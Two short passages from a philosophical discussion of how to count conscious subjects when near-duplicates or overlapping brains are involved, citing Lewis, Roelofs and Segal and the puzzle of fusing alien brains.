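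David Lewis proposed counting clouds in this way, and Roelofs defends counting subjects the same way when we decide whom to help. Segal thinks moral decisions require a strict count. He infers that, other things being equal, we should give a kidney to the patient with the larger surface area, because that would save more conscious beings. He takes results like this as a reason to doubt that we are material things, but they are at least as good a reason to count near-duplicates once.

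That provision is easy to apply to a brain and the same brain minus a neuron. It also gives the expected answers for the aliens, with two subjects in Tiny Overlap and one in Massive Overlap. But as their brains fuse, the share of experiences they have in common rises smoothly from almost none to almost all, and nothing determines how much they must share to count as one subject.
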